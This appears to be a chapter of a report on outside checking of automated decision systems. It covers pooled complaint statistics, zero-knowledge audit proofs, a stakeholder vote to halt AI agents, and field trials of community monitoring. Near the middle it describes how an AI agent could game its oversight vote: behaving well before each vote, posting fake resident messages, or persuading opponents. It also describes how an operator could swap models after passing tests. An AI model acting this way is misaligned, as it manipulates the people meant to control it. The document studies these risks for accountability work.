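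Social audits may soon have to deal with software. The Government of India's new rural jobs law, *The Viksit Bharat—Guarantee for Rozgar And Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)* (2025), took effect on 1 July 2026. It keeps the village audits and requires local officials to ensure "timely and appropriate action" on the findings. It also promotes artificial intelligence for audits and "fraud-risk mitigation". Village councils must hand over digital records and geo-tagged photographs along with the wage lists, but the law does not expressly mention risk scores or the reasons for them. If software flags a worker as a likely fraud, the village assembly may be able to check the worker's attendance without learning why the software flagged them.

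## Technical proposals: pooled complaints, cryptographic proofs and stakeholder halt votes

A wrongly matched family in Telangana could not tell how many others had the same problem, and Uber's drivers found a pattern that the company had no duty to act on. Researchers have proposed technical remedies for both weaknesses. One method pools complaints until they reveal a pattern, another lets an operator prove the result of an audit without disclosing its files, and a third lets affected people vote to cut off an AI agent's computing power.

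### Pooling complaints about one system

In April 2025 OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT, and users began posting examples of the chatbot endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the change about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, observe that many similar reports may indicate a fault in the system, even though one bad experience need not. Social media is a poor way to collect such reports because posts spread when they are funny or alarming, so a fault that affects only a small group may never attract attention.

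They therefore propose a permanent arrangement called aggregated individual reporting:

1. People affected by one particular system report bad experiences to an administrator. This could be the operator, a customer that uses the system, or an outside body such as a regulator or charity.
2. The administrator combines the reports over time to find out whom the system harms, and how.
3. If the reports meet a set condition, the administrator acts on them, for example by opening an investigation or gathering evidence for a discrimination case.

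Existing databases of AI incidents mostly collect news stories about many different systems, so nobody can use them to work out how often one system harms a particular group. The best working precedent is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) in the United States, where an unusual number of reports about a side effect can lead to further research. Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no public equivalent for AI in mainstream use. Their nearest example is a study of software that writes up doctors' appointments, in which healthcare workers, not patients, made the reports. The right to complain under the EU's AI Act could supply reports from affected people if the authorities pooled them.

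### A test for over-represented groups

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, worked out when a pile of complaints is evidence that a system harms one group more than others. Their test compares the group's share of the reports with its share of everyone the system has dealt with. The administrator picks a factor, *β*, and looks for groups where

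share of reports > *β* × share of users

A *β* of 1 would pick out any excess. Higher values allow for the possibility that some groups complain more readily than others.

The administrator repeats the test after every report, so that a problem can come to light early. But each repetition gives chance another opportunity to cause a false alarm, and so does each extra group. The test compensates by demanding more evidence. In its simplest version, the administrator flags a group once its number of reports reaches

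*βμt* + ½ √(2.07 *t* × ln(*k*(2 + log₂ *t*)² ÷ *α*))

Here *t* is the number of reports so far, *μ* is the group's share of users, *k* is the number of groups, and *α* is the highest acceptable chance of ever flagging any group wrongly. The first term is the number of reports the group may account for without suspicion, and the second is a margin for random variation.

Suppose people with irregular wages make up 20 per cent of the claimants at a welfare office. An ombudsman tests ten groups with a *β* of 1.5 and accepts a 10 per cent risk of a false alarm. For this group, the ombudsman checks whether it accounts for more than 30 per cent of complaints. Suppose it accounts for 45 per cent.

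| Complaints so far | 30 per cent of them | Number needed for a flag | Number from the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 52 | 45 |
| 200 | 60 | 91 | 90 |
| 400 | 120 | 164 | 180 |

The group falls just short of the required number at 200 complaints and passes it soon afterwards. Its share of complaints stays the same, but the margin for chance shrinks from 21 per cent of the total at 100 complaints to 11 per cent at 400.

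Another version of the test works like a series of bets. The ombudsman starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and repeatedly bets that the next complaint will come from the group. With a moderate bet, each complaint from the group multiplies the stake by 1.35, and each complaint from anyone else multiplies it by 0.85. If the group's true share were 30 per cent or less, the stake would have at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100. With ten groups, the overall risk of a false alarm is therefore at most 10 per cent. If the share were 45 per cent, the stake would pass 100 after about 100 complaints, half as many as the simpler version needs. In the actual method, the size of the bet changes as reports come in.

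### Tests on vaccine reports and mortgage refusals

Dai and colleagues first tried the method on old VAERS reports that mentioned myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and set *β* at 2. The betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later medical studies confirmed that young men faced the greatest risk.

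The result is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. An administrator in early 2021 would have had to identify it, perhaps from the first published cases. VAERS also relies less on patients' willingness to complain than a welfare office would on its clients', because manufacturers and healthcare professionals have a duty to report.

The researchers had no mortgage complaints to analyse, so they simulated them from real applications to three large American lenders in 2019. They defined harm as being refused a loan despite having low debts relative to income. They sorted applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age, and tried three assumptions about which of the refused applicants would complain. The table gives averages for the betting version over 100 random orderings of the complaints. "Risk" is how often members of the first flagged group suffered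 the harm, compared with the average applicant.

| Who complains most | Reports needed, *β* = 1.2 | Risk | Reports needed, *β* = 1.8 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| People with weak finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The flagged groups had a raised risk on average even when most complaints came from people with weak finances, whom a lender had more reason to refuse. But the test needs far more reports when *β* is stricter. Its simpler version, with a *β* of 1.8 and complaints mainly from people with healthy finances, raised no alarm within 40,000 reports in any of 100 trials. New York's agency received two complaints about hiring tools in two years, which is too few for any version of the test.

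The measure of risk can also mislead because it counts harmful refusals per applicant in the group. A group can score highly because more of its members have healthy finances, even if lenders refuse those members no more often than financially healthy applicants from other groups. An investigator would have to compare refusal rates among applicants with similar finances before accusing a lender of discrimination.

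### When some groups complain more readily

A group can be over-represented among complaints because the system harms it more often or because its members are more willing to complain. The two effects multiply:

share of reports ÷ share of users = relative risk × relative readiness to complain

The group's relative risk is its rate of harm divided by the average rate. Its relative readiness is its number of complaints per case of harm divided by the average number. If relative readiness is at most *b*, a flag at *β* means that the group's relative risk is at least *β* ÷ *b*. In Dai and colleagues' example, a *β* of 1.75 and a *b* of 1.25 give a relative risk of at least 1.4.

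The ombudsman cannot work out *b* from the reports alone. Suppose the welfare office has 20,000 claimants, 4,000 of them with irregular wages, and only people the software has wronged complain. The table shows two ways the test could mislead the ombudsman.

| | People wronged | Share who complain | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: irregular wages | 400 (10%) | 60% | 240 |
| A: everyone else | 1,600 (10%) | 20% | 320 |
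| B: irregular wages | 800 (20%) | 15% | 120 |
| B: everyone else | 1,600 (10%) | 30% | 480 |

In case A, the software treats both groups alike, but a union helps people with irregular wages to complain, so they account for 43 per cent of complaints and the ombudsman flags them. In case B, the software makes wrong decisions about them twice as often as about other claimants, but many are afraid of losing their benefits if they complain. They account for 20 per cent of complaints, the same as their share of claimants, so the test does not flag them.

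Differences this large can occur. In the mortgage simulation where people with weak finances complained most, one group made 2.7 times as many complaints per case of harm as the average. A flag at a *β* of 1.8 would guarantee only that the group's relative risk was at least 0.67, so the group might be harmed less often than average. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate, ideally with a random sample of cases, and the absence of one is weak evidence that a system is fair. The ombudsman also needs to know the make-up of everyone the system has dealt with, and often only the operator has those figures.

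### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

An investigator who follows up an alarm will want to test the operator's records and model. The operator may refuse to share them because of privacy or trade secrets. In Amsterdam, officials ran the tests themselves, so the journalists had to trust the city's numbers. Cryptography can let outsiders check such results without seeing the records or model.

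A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The operator feeds a file and some secret random digits into a hash function and publishes the short string of characters it produces. Nobody can recover the file from the string, and the operator cannot later find a different file that produces the same string.

A zero-knowledge proof then lets the operator prove a statement about the sealed file to others without opening the file. The statement might be that a certain model, applied to certain records, wrongly flagged 12 per cent of applicants. Software turns the calculation into equations between whole numbers, and the calculation is right if they all hold. For example, 17 ÷ 5 is 3 with remainder 2, which becomes 17 = 3 × 5 + 2 and a check that the remainder is smaller than 5.

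There may be billions of these equations, so the proof system encodes them as polynomials, which can be tested at a few random points. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. If the operator cheats, the polynomial will differ from the correct one almost everywhere, and testing a random point from an enormous range will almost certainly reveal the difference. Extra random values hide the contents of the file from the person checking.

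### A zero-knowledge audit, step by step

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built a system called ZkAudit that covers both the training of a model and later tests of it. An audit goes as follows:

1. The operator commits to every record in its training data and publishes the commitments.
2. A public source of random numbers sets the order in which the model will learn from the records, so the operator cannot choose a convenient one.
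3. The operator trains the model and produces a proof for each step. It then commits to the finished weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's output.
4. An auditor sends the operator a test, such as a comparison between demographic groups.
5. The operator runs the test in private. It publishes the answer with a proof that it used the committed data and weights.
6. Anyone can check the proofs, each of which takes about a hundredth of a second.

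Producing the proofs is much slower. Proving a single training step on one image took 47.5 to 328.3 seconds, depending on how precisely the system handled fractions. The researchers tried several audits on public datasets of film ratings and flower photographs, and estimated their cost at cloud-computing prices.

| Audit | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Find where a film ranks in a recommender's list, to within 5 percentage points | $0.42 |
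| The same, to within 1 percentage point | $10.59 |
| Check a training set for copyrighted images, or summarise its demographic make-up | $108 |
| Train a recommender twice, to see how a change would affect its output | $8,456 |

The models were small by current standards, but so are many of the models that public bodies use. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple income classifier with 110 parameters. Proving one output took about 0.6 seconds on a desktop computer, roughly 100,000 times as long as computing it. If each score from Amsterdam's 15-input model took as long to prove, the city could have proved all 1,582 scores from its pilot in about a quarter of an hour.

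An operator with far more decisions could prove only a random sample of them. Scaramuzza and colleagues found that proving one output in a thousand cut the average time to about 1.5 milliseconds per output. The operator must commit to all its outputs before it learns which ones the auditor has picked. If it secretly used another model for 1,000 of 100,000 decisions, a sample of one in a thousand would have about a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of one in a hundred would almost certainly include one.

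Proofs for large language models have improved quickly in 2026. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a 32-billion-parameter model's calculation over 4,096 tokens (word fragments) in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge and would gradually leak a secret model's weights, so they suit models whose weights are already public. The proof covers a whole-number version of the model, whose top-ranked next token matched the original's only 86.3 per cent of the time on one test.

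FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November, keeps the weights secret. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says it is meant to let a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Pogorelec (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. By default, each proof checks a single token, and Solberg notes that a reply the provider had cut short would pass as complete.

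Training is harder to prove because it repeats the calculation over vast amounts of text. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving the operations it covers takes 130.6 seconds for one 512-token passage through a 13-billion-parameter model, plus the time to commit to the weights.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof shows that a calculation was done correctly, but not that the data were accurate. Suppose a welfare office flagged 400 people and its own investigators found that 200 of the flags were wrong. Before committing to the records, the office relabels 100 of these mistakes as correct. It can then produce a valid proof that only 25 per cent of its flags were wrong. It could also leave out the most embarrassing cases. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit does not protect against manipulated data. If Amsterdam had used such a proof, the journalists would still have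 had to trust the city's records, though not its arithmetic.

*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) offers a partial defence. People who send a query to the model also give the auditor a commitment to that query, so the operator cannot alter its copy before the audit. This would not help job applicants who never learn that software assessed them. A commitment also cannot show whether an investigator was right to call a flag correct.

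*FairZK* (2025) calculates fairness from a model's weights and summary information about its inputs, without a specific dataset. An operator therefore cannot choose a flattering set of test cases, but somebody still has to confirm that the summary is accurate, and the result does not count the model's mistakes about actual applicants. Proving the fairness of a model with 47 million parameters took 343 seconds.

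An operator could also commit to a fair model, pass every test and then run a harsher one on real applicants. Scaramuzza and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software behaved differently during tests, and they accept that their framework does not prevent it. The best cryptographic remedy is to issue a proof with every output that the committed model produced it, which the applicant or a charity can check against the published commitment. *FairProof* (2024) treats this as a basic requirement, because a certificate of fairness means little unless the same model makes every prediction. Special hardware that records which model is running is cheaper, but everyone has to trust the manufacturer.

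Even a proof for every decision would not have helped Bismillah Bee in Telangana, because the problem was the software's matching rule, and a proof could only have confirmed that the software applied the rule correctly.

An operator can also refuse to take part, as social media platforms do when they withhold posts from dispute bodies. Regulators would have to require proofs and specify the test, since a proof that a system meets one measure of fairness does not show whether it meets others. The ZkAudit paper reports no such audit of a live decision system, and Scaramuzza and colleagues leave industry trials to future work.

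### Paying to authorise or halt an agent

Pooled complaints and proofs produce evidence, but somebody else has to act on it. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a mechanism under which affected people's decision would take effect automatically. It applies to AI agents and exists only as a formal model, with no deployment or experiment so far.

The mechanism controls an agent through its supply of computing power. Before each period of operation, affected people can spend a special governance currency to authorise the agent or to halt it. If the authorising side wins, the agent receives a digital licence with an expiry date and a computing budget. The chip stops running it when either is used up. Each side's strength depends on its contributions *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on:

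support = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)²

This formula, known as quadratic funding, favours many small contributions over one large one. Five people who contribute 4 units each, or 20 in total, produce support of (5 × √4)², or 100. One person who contributes 36 units produces support of 36.

An agent may start if it meets three conditions:

- Independent safety evaluators have certified its operation.
- Support for authorising it reaches a minimum level.
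- That support exceeds support for halting it by a starting margin.

Once running, it stops unless it continues to meet the same conditions with a smaller margin. Suppose the minimum is 50, the starting margin is 40, the continuing margin is 20, and the safety certificate stays valid throughout.

| Period | Spent to authorise | Spent to halt | Support for each side | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
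| 1 | Five people, 4 each | One person, 36 | 100 and 36 | 64 | Starts |
| 2 | Four people, 4 each | One person, 36 | 64 and 36 | 28 | Continues |
| 3 | Four people, 4 each | One person, 36; another, 4 | 64 and 64 | 0 | Stops |
| 4 | Four people, 4 each | One person, 36 | 64 and 36 | 28 | Stays off |

The contributions in periods 2 and 4 are identical, but the agent runs only in period 2, because restarting takes a larger majority than continuing. This favors keeping a stopped agent off and prevents it from switching on and off with every small change of opinion. A larger difference also gives the agent more computing power, up to a ceiling that voters cannot raise.

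### Who votes, and on what evidence

The formula works only if each participant is a verified, distinct person. If the objector who spent 36 units could open nine accounts and spend 4 from each, the support for halting would rise from 36 to (9 × 2)², or 324, without using more units. Chandra and colleagues assume that some other system prevents this. Checking identities would not be enough, because the objector could get the same result by giving 4 units each to eight friends, all of them real people. Chandra and colleagues also assume that outside safeguards deal with collusion.

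Chandra and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the outcome reflects how many people care and how strongly, rather than just how much they spend. But the proof depends on participants knowing one another's stakes and on the most cohesive outcome prevailing, and neither is likely in a city where most people are strangers. They also concede that the formula only partly corrects for wealth and that low turnout would weaken the guarantees.

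The vote measures what people want but doesn't verify what the agent has done. Participants can consult the agent's record, published evaluations and outside audits, but they may vote for any reason. If many people benefit from an agent that seriously harms a few, the majority can keep it running. The operator must post a bond, which it forfeits if an investigation confirms harm. But the money goes only to harmed people who had paid to halt the agent, so a harmed benefit claimant who hadn't known about the vote would receive nothing.

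Hardware can record which model ran and how much computing power it used, but not whether anyone was harmed. A trusted auditor or something like a court would have to decide that, with a right of appeal. The automatic halt also depends on who holds the digital key that signs the licences, because an operator with the key could issue its own.

Few operators would volunteer for this, so Chandra and colleagues suggest that regulators could require it, or that co-operatives and local authorities could adopt it for agents they own. As an incentive, the scheme would limit what an operator owed for harm caused by its agent to the value of the bond, provided the operator had stayed within its licence. They think the mechanism best suits agents with a definite community, reversible effects and measurable results, such as one that allocates a city's electricity. They rate agents that deliver public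 benefits as a medium fit. A computing budget is a weak control over a small scoring model, which could use very little computing power to flag thousands of people.

The hardest problem is that a capable agent might influence the people who vote on it. It could behave especially well before each vote, flood the debate with messages that seem to come from satisfied residents, or persuade opponents directly. Basing compensation on confirmed harm instead of public opinion would limit what the agent could gain from this, but votes would still decide whether it runs. Chandra and colleagues have not found a rule that withstands such manipulation.

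## Surveys, comparison studies and trials of outside checking

Amsterdam dropped its welfare-fraud model after outsiders objected to it, and Colorado passed a pay-disclosure law after drivers pooled their records. Neither case establishes that the checking caused the change, because nobody knows what Amsterdam's alderman or Colorado's legislators would have done without it. The effect of the social audits in Andhra Pradesh can't be isolated either, because every district had them, so there were no unaudited districts for comparison.

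Researchers use a comparison group to estimate what would have happened without outside checking. Suppose a welfare agency has 40 offices that each set their own threshold for flagging claims, and claimants' representatives start checking files in 20 of them. A year later, the share of flags that are wrong has fallen from 30 to 20 per cent in those offices. If it has also fallen from 30 to 24 per cent in the other 20, the checking accounts for only about 4 points of the 10-point fall. The two groups of offices must be alike to begin with, and the surest way to achieve that is to assign offices by lottery, as in a randomised trial.

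Nobody appears to have run a randomised trial of outside checking on an automated decision system. The existing randomised trials concern roads and clinics. The closest study compares companies named in a public audit with companies the audit left out.

### How often outsiders take part

Trials may be lacking partly because outside participation in AI projects is rare. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems, with most questions about one particular system.

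| Group | Said the system affected this group | Had involved this group |
|---|---|---|
| People affected by the system who do not use it | 32% | 11% |
| The general public | 28% | 4% |

At least about two-thirds of the respondents whose systems affected non-users had not involved those non-users, and at least six in seven of those whose systems affected the general public had not involved the public. These are minimums because they assume that everyone who involved a group was working on a system that affected it. Respondents were no more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it, but this is weak evidence because only about 14 of them had involved affected non-users.

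Survey respondents mostly consulted outsiders by having them test prototypes (42 per cent) or the product's usability (41 per cent). By then, managers have usually decided what the system is for. Kallina and colleagues compared these practices with 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD and the World Health Organization. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended participation as a way to share decision-making power, but only 11 per cent of respondents gave a similar reason for involving stakeholders. Their most common reason was to understand stakeholders' needs.

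The sample is not representative. The researchers recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Prolific had no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers relied on people's own accounts of their experience. The survey was also about commercial development, and a welfare office may behave differently from a software company.

Research projects seem to have a similar weakness. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), which drew on a literature review and interviews with 12 researchers and practitioners, found "enormous variation" in what people mean by participation. Kallina and colleagues describe 80 published projects in which most of the researchers involved outsiders but did not let them influence the core objectives.

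Participatory audits are uncommon even among projects that give outsiders some influence. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, collected 131 such projects from around the world and classified only six as participatory audits. Participation was most common in defining the problem (85 projects) and in governance (72), and least common in training the model (16) and developing it (9), with some projects counted at more than one stage. The collection can't be used to estimate what share of all AI projects involve the public, because it includes only projects with documented participation. Mushkani also searched mainly in English and German, and warns against treating the collection as a census.

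### Face-analysis companies named in a public audit

In 2018 an audit called Gender Shades tested commercial software that guessed people's gender from photographs. It named three companies, IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, and reported how their error rates differed by gender and skin colour. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three companies' products in August 2018 on the same photographs, and also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

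All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The table shows how much their error rates fell and gives the error rates of the two other companies in the follow-up.

| People in the photographs | Fall in error rate at the three named companies | Amazon's error rate | Kairos's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.72 to 8.3 percentage points | 8.66% | 6.60% |
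| Darker-skinned women | 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points | 31.37% | 22.50% |

At least one named company's error rate fell by 30.4 points, so it must have started at 30.4 per cent or higher, which is about as bad as Amazon's rate in the follow-up. Amazon and Kairos performed significantly worse overall than the named companies' new versions.

The new releases came quickly, so the publicity probably had some effect, but the study's design cannot show how much. The study has no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, so they may have been improving too. The auditors did not choose the three companies at random, and those companies may have had better engineers or updates already on the way. The companies also knew what the audit measured and could have focused on that. The second test could show that their systems made fewer mistakes on these photographs, but not whether people whom a customer's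 system had misjudged were better off.

Researchers can do this kind of audit without the company's help because they supply the photographs and already know the right answers. A welfare-fraud model would be harder to audit this way because the public cannot use it and finding the correct answers requires an investigation.

The error rates are now only of historical interest. IBM told the US Congress in June 2020 that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the features that inferred gender and age. This evidence does not show that the audit led to either decision. *Actionable Auditing Revisited* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2023) reported that the real-world impact of such audits was still hard to understand.

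### What recent participatory audits compared

Researchers have since asked members of the public to do the auditing, but these studies measured what participants noticed, not whether an operator changed anything. In *Queering the Audits*, Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026) gave 16 queer participants at an AI conference half an hour to look for harms in four types of system, including a therapy chatbot and a content moderation model. The participants worked from descriptions and did not test a real product. Pranav and colleagues did not compare the workshop with an ordinary technical audit, and they acknowledge that they therefore cannot show that the participants found harms such an audit would miss. They call the workshop a proof of concept.

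Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026), in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, compared two search systems rather than two kinds of auditor. At three workshops, 21 people tried a simple keyword search and a more sophisticated AI ranking of the same Wikipedia articles. They quickly saw the faults of the keyword search and trusted the AI ranking more. The researchers then manipulated the AI ranking to put an irrelevant biography in the top five results. Participants at first accepted the list as genuine and became suspicious only after the organisers prompted them several times to look more closely.

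This resembles the automation bias that Green described in officials, and suggests that outside checkers can have it too. Rezk and colleagues did not test experts, who might have missed the same manipulation. The search system was built for the workshops, so the researchers could not measure any change in a live system.

### Audits and village meetings on Indonesian roads

Randomised trials of outside checking come from development economics and concern roads and clinics. They are therefore useful mainly for comparing community checks with official audits, and cannot show whether either would improve an algorithm.

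Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran a trial in 608 villages in Java that were about to surface a road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 for its project. An elected team bought the materials, hired the workers and had to explain its spending at open meetings. An average village had about 2,500 adults, but only 30 to 50 people usually came, mostly members of the local elite.

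A lottery gave some villages one or both of two kinds of extra checking:

- Official audit. Before work began, the village learned that government auditors would definitely inspect the project. The chance was normally about 4 per cent. The auditors later read out their findings at an open village meeting.
- Community checking. Villagers received hundreds of invitations to the accountability meetings. In half of these villages they also received anonymous comment forms, which they could return in sealed boxes, and the meeting heard a summary.

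To measure corruption, engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate how much material they contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken compared the estimated cost of each road with the amount the village claimed to have spent, and counted the difference as missing. He built several test roads to allow for materials that builders normally lose during construction.

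| Type of checking | Spending examined | Missing without it | Missing with it | Estimated effect, in percentage points | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official audit | Whole road | 27.7% | 19.2% | −8.5 | 0.058 |
| Invitations | Whole road | 25.2% | 23.0% | −2.1 | 0.556 |
| Invitations and comment forms | Whole road | 25.2% | 22.8% | −2.2 | 0.455 |
| Invitations | Wages | 36.9% | 18.0% | −18.7 | 0.058 |
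| Invitations | Materials | 20.9% | 22.1% | +1.4 | 0.725 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the checking had no effect. The first two rows start from different figures because villages without an audit may have had invitations, and villages without invitations may have had an audit. The estimated effects are adjusted for this, so they differ slightly from the simple difference between the figures in each row.

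The official audits reduced missing spending by almost a third. The evidence for this is only moderately strong for the road alone, but stronger when Olken included the smaller works attached to it (*p* = 0.034). The invitations raised attendance at each meeting by about 15 people, mostly ordinary villagers, and made a discussion of corruption more likely, but had no clear effect on overall spending.

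Allowing for the margin of error, the invitations could have cut missing spending by as much as 9 percentage points or raised it by almost 5, so they may still have been useful. The evidence for the official audit is stronger, but the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

Villagers were better at protecting wages than materials. Teams often stole by persuading people to work for nothing and then charging the project for their labour, so a worker who came to the meeting could demand the money. Nobody had the same personal stake in missing gravel. Materials made up about two-thirds of the cost of a road and unskilled labour only a fifth, so the saving on wages barely affected the total. Afridi and Iversen found a similar division between villagers and audit teams in India.

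The villagers had a formal power that many outsiders in the AI cases lacked, because the team could not draw its next instalment until a meeting had approved its accounts. Pandey and Saxena treat the power to refuse as the first condition for escaping the legibility trap. In Java this power had little effect by itself, and fewer than one meeting in thirty took serious action such as calling for an outside audit or demanding money back. This may be partly because refusing to approve the accounts would have delayed the village's own road.

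Even with official audits, about a fifth of the money went missing. Auditors reported problems in 90 per cent of villages, but these were mostly faults in paperwork that could not support a prosecution. Relatives of the project's head were also 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages. Olken suspects that some officials replaced theft with favours to their families, though relatives may have been more reliable workers.

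The official audit also complemented public pressure. Its effect was largest where the village head faced an election within two years, and there the share of missing money fell to about 6 per cent. The auditors provided evidence that villagers could not easily gather themselves but could act on when they voted.

### Three trials in Ugandan clinics

Community checking had much larger effects in a trial in rural Uganda. *Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2009) covered 50 government clinics, and a lottery assigned half of them to a programme of meetings held by local organisations. Villagers and staff received report cards on their clinic's performance, then agreed on a plan to improve it. After a year, deaths among children under five were 26 per cent lower than around the other clinics, and 20 per cent more outpatients came for treatment.

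Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson (2017) found in *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring* that much of this improvement lasted. More than four years after the programme began, deaths among children under five were still 23 per cent lower. They also tested a cheaper version at another 25 clinics, with the meetings but no information about staff performance. After two years, this version had done little for health or the quality of care.

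The plans explain part of the difference. Villagers without report cards mostly asked for things that only others could provide, such as more government money, while those with report cards focused on problems the clinic could fix, including absent staff and long waits. This is the best experimental evidence that people need to see performance data before they can check a service, and it fits the distinction between consultation and verification. However, the two versions started three years apart at different clinics, and the second trial was so small that it could reliably detect only a very large fall in deaths. Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the trials for direct comparison, although the difference between the results was statistically clear for several outcomes, including infant deaths and use of the clinics.

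About ten years after the first trial, another team tried to repeat the original programme as closely as possible. Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, compared clinics that received the full programme with clinics that received none, 187 in all, and followed 7,288 households.

| | Original programme | Meetings without report cards | Later repeat |
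|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics | 50 | 25 | 187 |
| Data on the clinic's performance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Time until results | 1 year, then more than 4 | 2 years | 8 months, then 20 |
| Deaths of children under five | 26% lower, then 23% lower | Little effect | No effect |
| Use of the clinic | 20% more outpatients after 1 year | Little effect | No effect |

The repeat study found that quality of care improved by 0.070 standard deviations and patients' satisfaction by 0.077, both below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call a weak effect. The clearest practical gain was that clinics were 5.9 percentage points less likely to run out of important medicines. Villagers did not monitor the staff any more than before, so the staff had probably responded to the programme itself.

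Raffler and colleagues think the results differed mainly because Ugandan health care had improved in the meantime, leaving fewer easy gains. They did find a significant reduction in the areas that had the most child deaths at the start. This explanation is plausible, but they looked at many subgroups, and some are likely to show an effect by chance. The first trial may also have overestimated the benefit. With only 50 clinics, it could easily have missed a modest effect, and small trials that do find an effect tend to exaggerate it.

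The repeat study also shows how few people a community programme may reach. Community meetings drew about 100 people on average, but fewer than one in five households around the clinics had heard of them. People who attended could see that their clinic performed worse than others in the district, but not whether lazy staff or late drug deliveries were to blame. They also had no practical way to punish a nurse who did not come to work.

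Local government health officials did have some authority over the staff, and the organisers invited them to the meetings. Where they attended, the programme's effect on the quality of care was nearly twice as large, while monitoring by villagers was no higher. Staff may have worked harder because officials with power over them were watching. But the officials chose which meetings to attend, and they may have preferred clinics that were already more willing to improve. Randomly assigning officials to meetings would have separated the two explanations.
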